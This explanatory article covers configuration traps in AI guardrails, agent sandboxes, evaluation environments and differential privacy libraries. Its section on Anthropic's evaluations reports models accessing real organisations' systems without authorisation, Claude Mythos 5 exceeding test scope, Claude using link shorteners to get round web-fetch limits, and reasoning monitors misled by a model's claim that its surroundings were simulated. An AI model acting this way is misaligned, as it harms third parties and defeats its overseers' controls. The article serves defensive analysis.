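### Settings that LiteLLM accepts and ignores

Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept its recommended configuration without an error but ignore some of the settings, including `fail_on_error`. This resembles Keras ignoring `safe_mode`, but the consequences are probably milder. LiteLLM states that the strict value preserves its earlier behaviour, so older versions would have blocked requests after an error regardless of the setting, surprising only administrators who had chosen the permissive value.

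Fiddler's own settings contain a worse trap, because writing `pii: true` does not turn on the check for personal data. An administrator has to write `enabled: true` underneath `pii`. Teams at Amazon and PayPal made a similar mistake when they set curl's name check to `true`. Listing one check also switches off any that the list leaves out, so an administrator who only wants to adjust the check for personal data can lose the one for passwords. Fiddler documents both problems on the same page as the configuration.

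LiteLLM handles some invalid values better. If the setting for whether a guardrail runs on streamed or complete replies is invalid, the gateway logs a warning at startup and runs the guardrail on both.

### Finding out whether a check ran

LiteLLM can name the guardrails it applied in a reply header, and a caller can request a record of each one. The record is an empty list if none ran, which would have exposed the faults in guardrails attached to a model. Streamed replies do not include the record. It also would not have exposed the Bedrock fault or a timeout inside Fiddler, because in both cases the guardrail ran and reported no problem.

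A more dependable test is to send something the guardrail should stop. Fiddler's setup instructions use a fake password, fake personal data and a harmless question, so the administrator sees one request blocked, one altered and one left alone. The result applies only to the route, format and version tested. An administrator whose users stream replies to a coding agent would have to repeat the test with that setup, and again after each upgrade.

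## Sandboxes that were open to the internet: Anthropic's runtime and its test environments

A guardrail can misjudge a message or never see it, so developers often run an agent in a sandbox as well. If the sandbox has no network connection, an agent that follows hostile instructions can't send the user's files to anyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice admitted that a sandbox it described as offline was connected to the internet. A programming error in its sandbox-runtime tool misled the tool's users, and a misconfiguration in its cybersecurity tests misled Anthropic's own staff.

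### When an empty list meant everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the open-source sandbox-runtime to contain the commands that the model writes. Users list the permitted domains in a setting called `allowedDomains`. The documentation said "Empty array = no network access", so a user who wanted complete isolation would write something like this:

```json
{"network": {"allowedDomains": []}}
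```

Before version 0.0.16, this setting gave the sandboxed program the whole internet. The relevant code worked roughly like this:

```javascript
const allowedDomains = config.network?.allowedDomains ?? []
const needsProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0
const restrictNetwork = needsProxy
```

The first line reads the user's list, and the `??` substitutes an empty list if the user has not supplied one. The second line tests whether the list has any entries. The security company Miggo traced the flaw to the next step, where the code used the result to decide whether to restrict the network at all.

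| User's setting | Entries | Access in the old code | Access after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `["example.com"]` | 1 | example.com only | example.com only |
| `[]` | 0 | The whole internet | None |
| No network settings | 0 | The whole internet | The whole internet |

On Linux, the sandbox enforces a list of allowed domains by cutting the program off from the network except through a proxy, which forwards requests only to those domains. With an empty list, the proxy would have nothing to forward, so the code was right not to start one. But the code also left the program's network connection in place, as if no restriction were needed.

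A user who removed domains from the allowed list one at a time would have restricted the sandbox's network access further with each deletion, until deleting the last domain gave it unrestricted access. Testing the sandbox with one domain on the list would not have revealed this. The fault also produced no error, because programs that need the network run normally when they have access to it.

Anthropic's patch separated the decision to restrict the network from the decision to start the proxy. The sandbox now restricts the network whenever the user supplies any network settings, and starts the proxy only if there are domains to let through.

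### Separate values for none, all and unset

A list works well for naming specific domains but poorly for expressing "none" or "all", because developers disagree about what an empty list means. Some treat it as an allowlist with nothing on it, which should refuse everything, while others treat it as an unset filter, which blocks nothing. The `??` in Anthropic's code made this worse by turning a missing list into an empty one, so the next line could no longer distinguish users who had asked for isolation from users who had expressed no preference.

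Separate values remove the ambiguity. In an invented replacement for `allowedDomains`, the choices might be:

| What the user writes | Result |
|---|---|
| `network: none` | No access |
| `network: all` | The whole internet |
| `network: [example.com]` | example.com only |
| `network: []` | An error asking the user to choose `none` or `all` |
| Nothing | No access |

The last row reflects a separate decision. Even after Anthropic's patch, a user who supplied no network settings got access to the whole internet, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours no access.

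Other tools already use named values. Anyscale, the company behind the Ray computing framework, gives Ray's sandboxes a `network` setting. The default is `"none"`, and internet access requires `"public"`. The setting also accepts `"sandbox"`, which a reader could easily mistake for the most restrictive choice, but Anyscale recommends `"none"` for untrusted code.

Hawk is a system for running evaluations of AI models from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk's sandboxes start without internet access. At the stricter of its two isolation levels, an evaluator normally allows access to the whole internet by writing `allow_domains: ["*"]`. Hawk rejects `0.0.0.0/0`, the standard notation for every address, so a reviewer only has to look for `*` in the file.

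### "Proxy DNS resolution"

A GitHub user called bendrucker raised the sandbox-runtime problem on 18 November 2025. Three days later, a security researcher independently reported it through the bug bounty platform HackerOne and demonstrated it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November, in version 2.0.55.

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly, but few users would have learned of it. The changelog for version 2.0.55 listed a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" (the lookup of network addresses) but did not mention a security flaw. According to an account in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, Anthropic issued no advisory for Claude Code and did not notify its users. The account also describes a later flaw in the sandbox's network restrictions.

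The CVE that Anthropic obtained for sandbox-runtime appeared in early December. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the description, which says the sandbox failed if the user's policy "did not configure any allowed domains". That is accurate, but someone who had deliberately written `[]` could reasonably think they had configured the setting and were safe. The description also doesn't mention Claude Code, whose users might never have heard of the library inside it.

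The flaw was rated low in severity, which gave them little reason to investigate. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, GitLab gives it 2.3 under version 3.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 1.8 under version 4.0.

The severity score of 2.3 assumes that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine and can obtain only limited information. Those assumptions look odd for a sandbox. An attacker does need hostile code running inside the sandbox to exploit the flaw, which would be a good reason for a low score in most software, but a sandbox is meant to contain hostile code. If the attacker needs no special privileges and can read confidential files, the same formula gives 6.2, which counts as medium. The right score depends on what else the user's sandbox allowed, since a program that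 can't read any private files has little to send.

The researcher who reported the flaw through HackerOne asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code. Anthropic declined, saying that "the root cause is in the library". The researcher objected that people searching for security problems in Claude Code would not find this one. The researcher also pointed out that when the React web library had a serious flaw in December 2025, both React and Next.js, a framework built on it, received CVEs and their developers published advisories.

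Anthropic's reply is a fair argument against a second CVE, because a CVE normally covers the component that contains the fault, and assigning one to every product that includes the faulty library would create many duplicates. But the reply doesn't explain why the changelog didn't plainly mention the fault, even though doing so didn't require a CVE.

Vendors sometimes describe security fixes vaguely to give users time to update before attackers learn about the flaw. That reason was weak here, since the bug report and the repair were both public in the library's repository. Attackers who follow such repositories could have worked out the flaw from the change, while most users of Claude Code would have read nothing beyond the changelog.

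Installing version 2.0.55 closed the connection, but a user who had run untrusted code with an empty list before then might also have needed to check network logs and replace exposed passwords. The vague entry didn't make clear that the sandbox had been open, so users might not have known to do this.

### A prompt that said there was no internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities before releasing them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Irregular, an outside company that specialises in such tests, built the environments for some of these exercises.

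Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of the evaluation environments had been connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Three models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case.

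The sentence in the prompt had no effect on the network. Only the configuration of Irregular's environment could enforce isolation, and nothing checked that the two matched. The sentence was much like the word "never" in the documentation of the invented `safe_ask` function, except that the people who wrote the sentence also relied on it. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards it adds to released models, to measure what a model can do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

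Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company knew about it, though either could have caught it. It listed checks that would have helped, including testing every path to the internet before an exercise, watching the logs during it, and reading the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which company should have checked the connection in the first place. If each company assumes the other has sealed the environment, it can stay open even when both follow their own procedures.

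### Finding the open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The test environments in these cases were open to the internet, so the models had not needed to break out. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

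The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had access. Anthropic said in September that it had found these runs in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR. They included the fourth incident, from January 2026. So at least one test had run with an open connection six months before anyone at either company noticed.

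Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about harm, but transcripts show only what models did, so the search would miss an environment that was open to the internet if no model used the connection.

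In July, Anthropic suggested that the false statement in the prompt explained much of the models' behaviour, because they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic re-ran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept going until the evidence was unambiguous, so a more accurate prompt might have made little difference in that case. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

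The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar-looking incident on 4 August, but it had deliberately turned on internet access for the test, as it usually did in such tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's staff knew the model had internet access, though they may have misjudged what it would do.

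### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Earlier that year, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, an example of a fail-safe default, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

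Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run those tests offline by default and verify the configuration before each one. Testers should also ask the model to try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. This is a better test than reading the configuration because it can reveal a connection nobody intended.

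Anthropic also now advises that prompts give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false, and a model given that claim may treat a working connection as part of the simulation. An instruction still applies when the connection is open, but it doesn't block access, so it can only supplement real isolation.

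A new classifier checks for unexpected internet access during Anthropic's own tests. If it detects any, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In September, Anthropic reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. The false claim in the prompt could therefore also have caused a safety check to fail.

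In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have, sometimes using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations. This makes it harder to test skills such as online research, but a blanket rule is easier to check than a separate decision for each test.

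### A "sandbox" that is openly not one

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for evaluating models, lets an evaluator choose where a model's commands run with settings such as `sandbox="docker"`, which runs them in a container, and `sandbox="local"`, which runs them directly on the evaluator's machine. A reader who saw only `sandbox="local"` would probably infer more isolation than it provides.

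UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation lists `sandbox="local"` as "Local file system (no sandbox)", and UK AISI's *Sandboxes* adds that evaluators should use it only if the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. ZenML's *Local* describes a similar option in a tool for building machine learning pipelines and states in bold that it "provides no isolation". Both options are useful for purposes such as quick tests of harmless code. However, a colleague who reads only the code could still think `sandbox="local"` provides isolation, and a name such as `unsandboxed` would have avoided the problem.

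Evaluators can accidentally give Inspect's Docker sandbox internet access. If the evaluator provides no Docker Compose file, which describes how to set up containers, Inspect generates one that blocks network access. If the evaluator writes one, perhaps only to limit memory, it replaces the generated file entirely, and Docker's default of allowing outgoing internet connections applies. UK AISI explains this and tells evaluators to add `network_mode: none`. It also warns that this setting covers only programs inside the container, so a web search tool that runs outside it can still reach the internet.

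METR's Hawk relies less on evaluators reading such warnings. At its `strict` level, it refuses to start an evaluation if it can't apply one of the controls, and reports which setting is responsible. It also rejects any task that requests internet access when the evaluator has allowed none. However, Hawk runs a task that has no sandbox if `strict` is only the installation's default, and refuses it only if the evaluator set `strict` explicitly. METR documents this exception too, and advises evaluators to launch one small run and check what the sandbox can reach before starting a large one.

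## Differential privacy libraries that leak more than they report

Differential privacy is a mathematical method for publishing statistics about people, or training models on their data, without revealing much about any one of them. A differential privacy library adds random noise to its results and reports a limit on how much they can reveal. A result with too little noise looks like one with enough, so users have to trust the reported limit. They have no test as simple as trying to reach the internet from inside a sandbox. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations of differential privacy.

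### What the number means

Suppose a clinic publishes a daily count of its patients with HIV. The count is 41 on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, and a neighbour knows that only one new patient registered in between. The neighbour has learned that patient's status, although the clinic published no names.

With enough noise, either published figure could plausibly have come from either day's data. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every set A of possible results:

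```
P[M(D) is in A]  ≤  e^ε × P[M(D′) is in A]
```

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0, the results don't depend on the data at all, so they are useless. If ε is 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was in the data could become at most 73% sure. At ε = 2, the limit is 88%. Many systems use a looser version, which adds a tiny number δ (delta), such as one in a million, to the right-hand side.

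The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the exact answer. The sensitivity of a count is 1. The Laplace mechanism, the standard way to protect a count, draws noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale, or spread, is the sensitivity divided by ε, so a count gets noise of scale 1 at ε = 1 and scale 10 at ε = 0.1. The probability of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−|x|/scale), so changing the exact answer by 1 changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

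Each further result reveals a little more. Under the simplest rule the losses add up, so two results at ε = 1 have a total loss of 2. The data's owner sets a limit on this total, called the privacy budget, and a part of the library called the accountant tracks the running total.

A user who sets `epsilon=1` can infer exactly how much protection to expect, whereas people can disagree about what a flag such as `safe_mode` implies. An auditor can compare the stated epsilon with the one the code enforces.

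### A doubled count

Cebere and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that doubles a count before adding noise. In simplified form:

```python
def noisy_double(data, epsilon):
    doubled = 2 * len(data)
    return add_laplace_noise(doubled, sensitivity=1, epsilon=epsilon)
```

The code doubles a count but declares a sensitivity of 1. Adding one person raises the doubled count by 2, so the sensitivity should be 2, and the code adds only half the noise it needs. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, a shift of 2 changes the output probabilities by a factor of up to e^(2ε), so the true privacy loss is 2ε.

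| With `epsilon=1` | What the user expects | What the code provides |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy loss | 1 | 2 |
| Limit on the probability ratio | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Highest certainty, starting from 50% | 73% | 88% |

For three people the function might return 6.8, which is a plausible noisy version of 6. At most, a user would notice that the results were more accurate than expected, which few people would report as a problem.

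### Recording and replaying

An auditor can look for such errors by treating the program as a black box, running it many times on two datasets that differ by one person and checking whether the results differ more than ε allows. For a complicated program this can take an impractical number of runs, and a failure doesn't show which line is wrong. An auditor can also try to prove the program correct, but that usually means rewriting it in a specialised language.

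Cebere and colleagues built a tool called Re:cord-play that needs only two runs. It relies on the fact that private data should affect the rest of a differentially private program only through a few noise-adding functions, such as the Laplace mechanism. A developer marks those functions, along with any settings that should not depend on the data.

The tool first runs the program on one dataset. At each noise-adding function, it records the declared sensitivity, the exact value going in, the noisy value coming out and the state of the random number generator. It then runs the program on a dataset with one person added, removed or replaced. This time it reuses the noisy values from the first run instead of generating new noise, so everything after them should be identical. If the program takes a different path or a marked setting changes, private data has leaked into a part of the program that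 should not depend on it.

The tool also compares the exact values passed to each noise-adding function. In the doubling example, the datasets contain three and four people, so the values are 6 and 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity of 1, so the tool reports the line responsible.

An extended version runs each untrusted noise-adding function many times by itself and estimates its privacy loss. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole program.

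Each reported fault comes with two datasets that trigger it, which is strong evidence of a real error. A clean result is weaker evidence that an implementation is correct, because another pair of datasets might expose a fault. The auditors also stopped at the first fault they found in each implementation, so the libraries may well contain more.

### Too little noise

SmartNoise SDK, developed by Microsoft and the OpenDP project, made the most ordinary mistake. One of its functions calculates covariance, a measure of how two columns of data rise and fall together. It is supposed to limit every value to a fixed range first, so that nobody can affect the answer too much. The code, slightly simplified, was:

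```python
newdata = censor_data(data)
newdata = fill_missing(newdata)
trueval = covar(data)
```

The first two lines limit the values and fill in the missing ones, but the third line uses the original `data` instead of `newdata`. The library scaled its noise for incomes of up to, say, 200,000, so a billionaire's income could shift the answer far more than the noise could hide. On data with no outliers or missing values, both versions give the same answer, so a routine test could easily miss the mistake.

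IBM's Diffprivlib has functions much like those of scikit-learn. One part of its linear regression should calculate sensitivity by squaring the lower or upper limit of a column, whichever is larger in absolute size. The code used the lower limit for both. For temperatures between −10 and 40, that gives a sensitivity of 100 instead of 1,600. For ages between 0 and 100, it gives 0 instead of 10,000, and a sensitivity of 0 calls for no noise. Zero is the natural lower limit for ages, incomes and most counts, so this would not be rare.

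Synthcity generates synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. Its version of an algorithm called PrivBayes calculated the scale of its noise like this:

```python
2 * (n_features - K) / (n_items * epsilon)
```

`n_features` is the number of columns, `n_items` is the number of records, and `K` controls how many other columns the model links to each column. With ten columns, 1,000 records, `K` at 3 and ε at 1, the noise scale is 0.014. If `K` equals the number of columns, the scale is 0 and the library releases the true values, so this step gives no protection even to a user who asked for ε = 0.1. The library could have prevented this by raising an error when the scale is 0.

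Private-PGM, another synthetic data library, used too low a sensitivity for one of its algorithms, JAM. JAM ranks options by subtracting one private score from another. Replacing one person can raise one score by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the sensitivity is 4. JAM's original research code used 4, and the error appeared when the algorithm was moved into Private-PGM.

### Spending twice and counting once

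MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine undercounted the privacy loss for some columns of numbers. When a column had few distinct values, such as a number of children, the engine ran two noise-adding procedures, one to estimate the range of the values and one to find values common enough to keep. Each used the full ε, but the engine counted only one. If a user set ε to 1, the actual ε for such a column was 2.

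The error has the same effect on the guarantee as the doubled count. Each procedure adds the right amount of noise for the ε it receives, so someone who checked either one separately would have found nothing wrong.

### Reading private data for free

The remaining violations come from code that made a decision by looking directly at private data, without adding noise or charging the budget.

| Library | What the code read | What that could reveal |
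|---|---|---|
| Synthcity | The exact score of a pair of columns it had chosen with noise | Whether the score was above a threshold |
| Diffprivlib | The list of categories in the data | Whether a rare category occurs at all |
| dpmm (two algorithms) | The largest value in each column | Whether somebody has an unusually large value |
| MOSTLY AI | Whether any sequence of entries was longer than one | Whether such a sequence exists |
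| MOSTLY AI | The number of distinct values in a column | Whether it was above or below a limit such as 100 |
| Opacus | The number of records | The size of the dataset |

A hospital might use Diffprivlib to train a model that predicts diagnoses, with data in which only one patient has a particular disease. The model's list of possible diagnoses would then reveal that the hospital treated someone with that disease. Cebere and colleagues recommend that the user supply the list instead of letting the library take it from the data.

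Opacus, a library maintained by Meta for training PyTorch models, is the mildest case. Its `make_private` function uses the number of records to calculate the expected batch size. Opacus's guarantee is defined for datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one person, so the number of records should be private. It could be public if the definition instead replaced one person with another, since the size would stay the same. One person makes almost no difference in a dataset of a million, so the fault matters mainly for small datasets, and hardly at all if the owner has already published the size.

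Several libraries were unclear about which definition they used. Google's accounting library requires the user to choose one, so the mistake is harder to make.

### An error in the safe direction

SmartNoise SQL, which answers database queries, had a fault in how it calculated total privacy loss, but the fault did not weaken anyone's privacy. When a program answers many queries, an "advanced composition" formula can often show that the total loss is smaller than the sum of the losses from each query. The formula contains the logarithm of 1/δ, but the code used 1/δ itself. With δ at one in a million, the code used 1,000,000 instead of about 14. Because the formula takes the square root of this value, the affected term comes out about 270 times too large.

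The accountant also calculates other valid limits and uses the best one, so it always discarded the inflated figure and reported a more cautious total than necessary. The noise was unchanged, so the real guarantee was stronger than the reported one. Users wasted some of their privacy budget and might have had to stop running queries early.

The faults described in the paper appear to total 13 only if this one is counted, which would leave 12 that weakened privacy. Fitzsimons (2026), who worked on the audit, more carefully called them 13 "bugs" in a conference talk with the same title, though the talk's summary gives the number of libraries as 11.

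### Libraries that passed

The audit found no privacy violations in four libraries:

- OpenDP, where it covered two algorithms for synthetic data
- Google Differential Privacy, where it covered clustering
- JAX Privacy, from Google DeepMind
- PipelineDP, from OpenMined and Google

It covered only selected functions, so the results don't show that everything in these libraries is sound. Results also varied within a library. Private-PGM had one faulty algorithm and four with no violations, and Diffprivlib's clustering and histogram tools passed.

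Cebere and colleagues recommend that developers build on OpenDP or Tumult Analytics, which track sensitivity automatically. This recommendation is sound, since most of the faults were in calculations that developers had written by hand. But the audit did not cover Tumult Analytics, because the auditing tool can't yet handle programs that run across several machines.

The auditors separately tested six of the libraries with infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). Code that limits values to a range often checks whether a value is above the maximum or below the minimum. Both checks are false for NaN, so it passes through unchanged. If the final result is then NaN, anyone who sees it knows that the data contained such a record. This can be sensitive, for instance if NaN in a test result means the patient has not had the test. Only Google's library handled these values correctly throughout.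 The auditors acknowledge that the other developers probably never intended to support them.

### What maintainers have done

The auditors gave maintainers 60 days to fix the faults before publishing the details. Erb and Fitzsimons later reported in a blog post, *Research post*, that the maintainers of several libraries had agreed to add the new tests to the automated checks they run on every change. That should stop old faults from returning, as JAM's apparently did. The post does not name the libraries or list fixes, so users can't tell from it whether a particular version is safe.

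The paper singles out Opacus, where the problem with the number of records remained unpatched. Cebere had reported a similar issue to the project in 2022. The delay is easier to understand than it would be for Synthcity's fault, but a developer who trains on a few hundred medical records has reason to care.

### Shuffled data, Poisson guarantees

The audit covered mistakes that a maintainer would want to fix once told about them. Another gap came from a shortcut that most of the field knowingly took.

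The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Each training step uses a small batch of records. The program works out how each record would adjust the model, limits the size of each adjustment, adds the adjustments up and adds noise to the total. Since an attacker doesn't know which batch a person was in, or whether they were in one at all, the privacy guarantee is stronger than the noise alone would give. How much stronger depends on how the program chooses its batches.

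The standard calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides separately for each record and each batch whether to include it. Suppose there are 10,000 batches and each record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in each one. Some records will be in two or three batches, and about 37% will be in none.

Most training programs instead shuffle the records and split them into batches, so that each record appears in exactly one batch per pass. This is faster because modern hardware works best with batches of a fixed size, while Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size. Fetching random records can also be slow when the dataset is too large for memory. According to Google Research, the usual workaround is to shuffle but report the privacy loss as if the program had used Poisson sampling.

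This practice goes back to the 2016 paper in which Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD. They openly said that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Nobody knew how to calculate a tight guarantee for shuffling, and the difference seemed minor.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the gap between reported and actual privacy loss can be large. They attribute this to fixed-size batches, in which other people's records can help reveal the target's. Suppose every record contributes −1 except the target's, which contributes +1, and each batch has 100 records. Every batch then adds up to −100 except the target's, which adds up to −98, or −99 if the program ignores the target's record. With little noise, an attacker can spot the odd batch and tell whether the target's record was used.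 Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, so the totals vary anyway and the target's batch does not stand out.

Chua and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for one pass through the data, with 10,000 batches and δ at one in a million:

| Noise level | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At the lower noise level, the limit on the probability ratio rises from about 7 to more than 59,000, ignoring δ. Without shuffling, ε would be about 10.997, so shuffling provided almost no extra privacy in this setting. At the higher noise level, the privacy loss is at least eight times what a Poisson calculation gives, but still small enough that few people would object.

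### Measuring the gap

These figures come from a mathematical worst case. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attacker could learn in practice. The attacker watches a program train on a dataset and guesses whether it contains a target record. Over many runs, the attacker's success rate sets a minimum for ε. If the attacker reports the target in 20% of the runs that include it and 1% of the runs that don't, the ratio is 20 and ε must be at least 3. A claim of ε = 1, which allows a ratio of only 2.7, would be false.

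Researchers tested a simplified version of DP-SGD with 101 combinations of settings from two published projects that had trained private image and language models. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the measured privacy loss was substantially higher than the loss calculated by assuming Poisson sampling. The largest gap was in a language task, where the calculated loss was 3.00 and the measured loss was 12.73. For one image dataset the two were almost equal, at 6.24 and 6.39.

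The simplified test assumes an attacker who controls what every record contributes, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also tested weaker attackers on models they trained themselves. The results below are for a small model that classifies pictures of clothing, with a Poisson ε of 1.0.

| What the attacker controls | Batch size | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Every record (simplified version) | 100 | 4.06 |
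| The target and one record in each other batch | 100 | 3.46 |
| The target and one record in each other batch | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Only the target | 100 | below 1.0 |

The gap disappears when batches are larger or the attacker controls only the target. The measurements are minimums, so a figure below 1.0 shows only that this attack failed to disprove the claim. They also take a lot of computing. A million repetitions with a somewhat larger image model took almost 39 hours on a machine with four high-end graphics processors.

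An ordinary attacker who sees only the finished model would probably learn much less than any of these. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker, and organisations choose it over simpler methods for that reason. Readers will assume that a published ε holds against the strongest attacker, so one that holds only against weak attackers will mislead them.

### Shuffling in the wrong order

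Some programs don't fully shuffle the data either. When a dataset is too large to shuffle at once, a program may shuffle it one section at a time, so a record near the beginning always ends up in an early batch. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on 10,000 records at a Poisson ε of 0.1. They measured a privacy loss of 0.09 with full shuffling and 0.29 with shuffling in sections of 1,000.

The other variant comes down to the order of two commands:

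```python
dataset.shuffle(1000).batch(100)
dataset.batch(100).shuffle(1000)
```

The first line shuffles the records and then divides them into batches. The second divides them into batches and then shuffles the batches, so the same 100 records stay together. Shuffling batches instead of records raised the measured privacy loss from 0.09 to 1.00, ten times the Poisson figure, though only the strongest attacker could detect the increase.

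Both lines contain the word "shuffle" and run without an error, so a reviewer could easily mistake one for the other. In a search of public code on GitHub, Annamalai and colleagues found about 10,800 files with the right order and 290 with the wrong one. That code was for ordinary training, where the mistake does not affect a privacy guarantee, so the search does not measure how often people make it in private training.

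### Telling users, or fixing the sampling

Libraries differ in the information they give users about sampling. According to Chua and colleagues, TensorFlow Privacy has a function that calculates the privacy loss and includes a reminder that the result assumes Poisson sampling. The reminder is well placed, but people who read the result in a paper or on a product page won't see it.

Opacus is a rare exception because it can do the Poisson sampling that its privacy calculation assumes. This surprised at least one user, Anirban_Nath, who asked for batches of 6 and got batches of 7 and 10, as described in the PyTorch forum thread *Arbitrary batch sizes after passing dataloader through privacy engine*. A reply explained that the varying sizes were part of the privacy protection and promised to add this to the project's FAQ. If Opacus had shuffled the data without saying so, the batches would have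 looked right and the user would have had no reason to question them.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, suggests that large projects no longer need the shortcut, because correct sampling is much less awkward than it was in 2016. The paper first shows that the gap persists when training makes several passes through the data, then presents a practical way to use Poisson sampling on very large datasets. The program prepares batches on many machines in parallel and pads or trims each one to a fixed size. The padding does not affect the model, and the size is large enough that trimming is rare. Models trained this way were almost as accurate as models trained on shuffled batches with the same noise.

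### Noise with gaps in it

A library can leak private data even when its formulas are correct. The formulas assume that noise can take any value, but computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they can produce only certain values.

A toy example shows the problem. Suppose a noise generator can produce only −1.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5.

| True count | Possible published results |
|---|---|
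| 3 | 1.7, 2.6, 3.2, 3.9, 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.7, 3.6, 4.2, 4.9, 5.5 |

The lists have no number in common, so anyone who sees 3.9 knows that the true count is 3, however wide the noise is. Real generators can produce many more values, but they also leave gaps, and the gaps depend on the true answer. An attacker who examines the last few digits of a result can sometimes rule out one of two datasets. A probability on the right-hand side of the formula is then zero, and no ε is large enough to satisfy it.

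Researchers have known since at least 2012 that floating-point arithmetic can make differential privacy libraries leak information, but the problem has been hard to fix. Desfontaines's *Tiny bits matter* describes a class of attacks that affected Diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. OpenDP reworked its Laplace and Gaussian noise in version 0.5 to make it safe under floating-point arithmetic.

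Diffprivlib's response was less satisfactory. Desfontaines, who also worked on the 2026 audit, describes it in *Don't use diffprivlib*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*. Diffprivlib's developers published a fix in 2021, but they had shown only that it stopped one attack, not that the result was differentially private. Within three months, Desfontaines had found a variation of the attack that broke the fix. More than three years after Desfontaines told the developers, the library still contained the vulnerable code, and its documentation still suggested that the noise functions protected against reconstruction attacks. The post also cites usability studies in which people using Diffprivlib did not get the guarantees they expected.

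Desfontaines maintained a competing library and disclosed this. Diffprivlib's maintainers, who saw a draft a month before publication, did not dispute the flaws. They replied that the library was an introduction to the subject and "was never envisaged to be deployed in production use cases as-is". Until then, they had invited people on its front page to "build your own differential privacy applications". They changed that page to make the library's purpose clearer and said they expected to add newer research later. A teaching library doesn't need production-grade noise, but the maintainers should have told users about this limit on the front page years earlier.

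### Opacus's `secure_mode`

Opacus offers stronger noise as an option. According to its *Privacy Engine* documentation, users should set `secure_mode` to True if they require a "cryptographically strong DP guarantee".

It replaces PyTorch's ordinary random number generator with a secure one. An ordinary generator calculates its numbers from a hidden starting state, so someone who worked out that state could predict the noise and subtract it. A secure generator makes this infeasible.

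Secure mode also makes Opacus call the noise function four times for each value instead of once, as NHS England's *Opacus' secure mode* page explains. Adding four independent draws and dividing by two gives noise with the same spread, but makes it much harder to work backwards from the last digits. More draws would be safer and slower. This method defends against particular attacks but is not a proof of security, as the history of Diffprivlib's fix shows.

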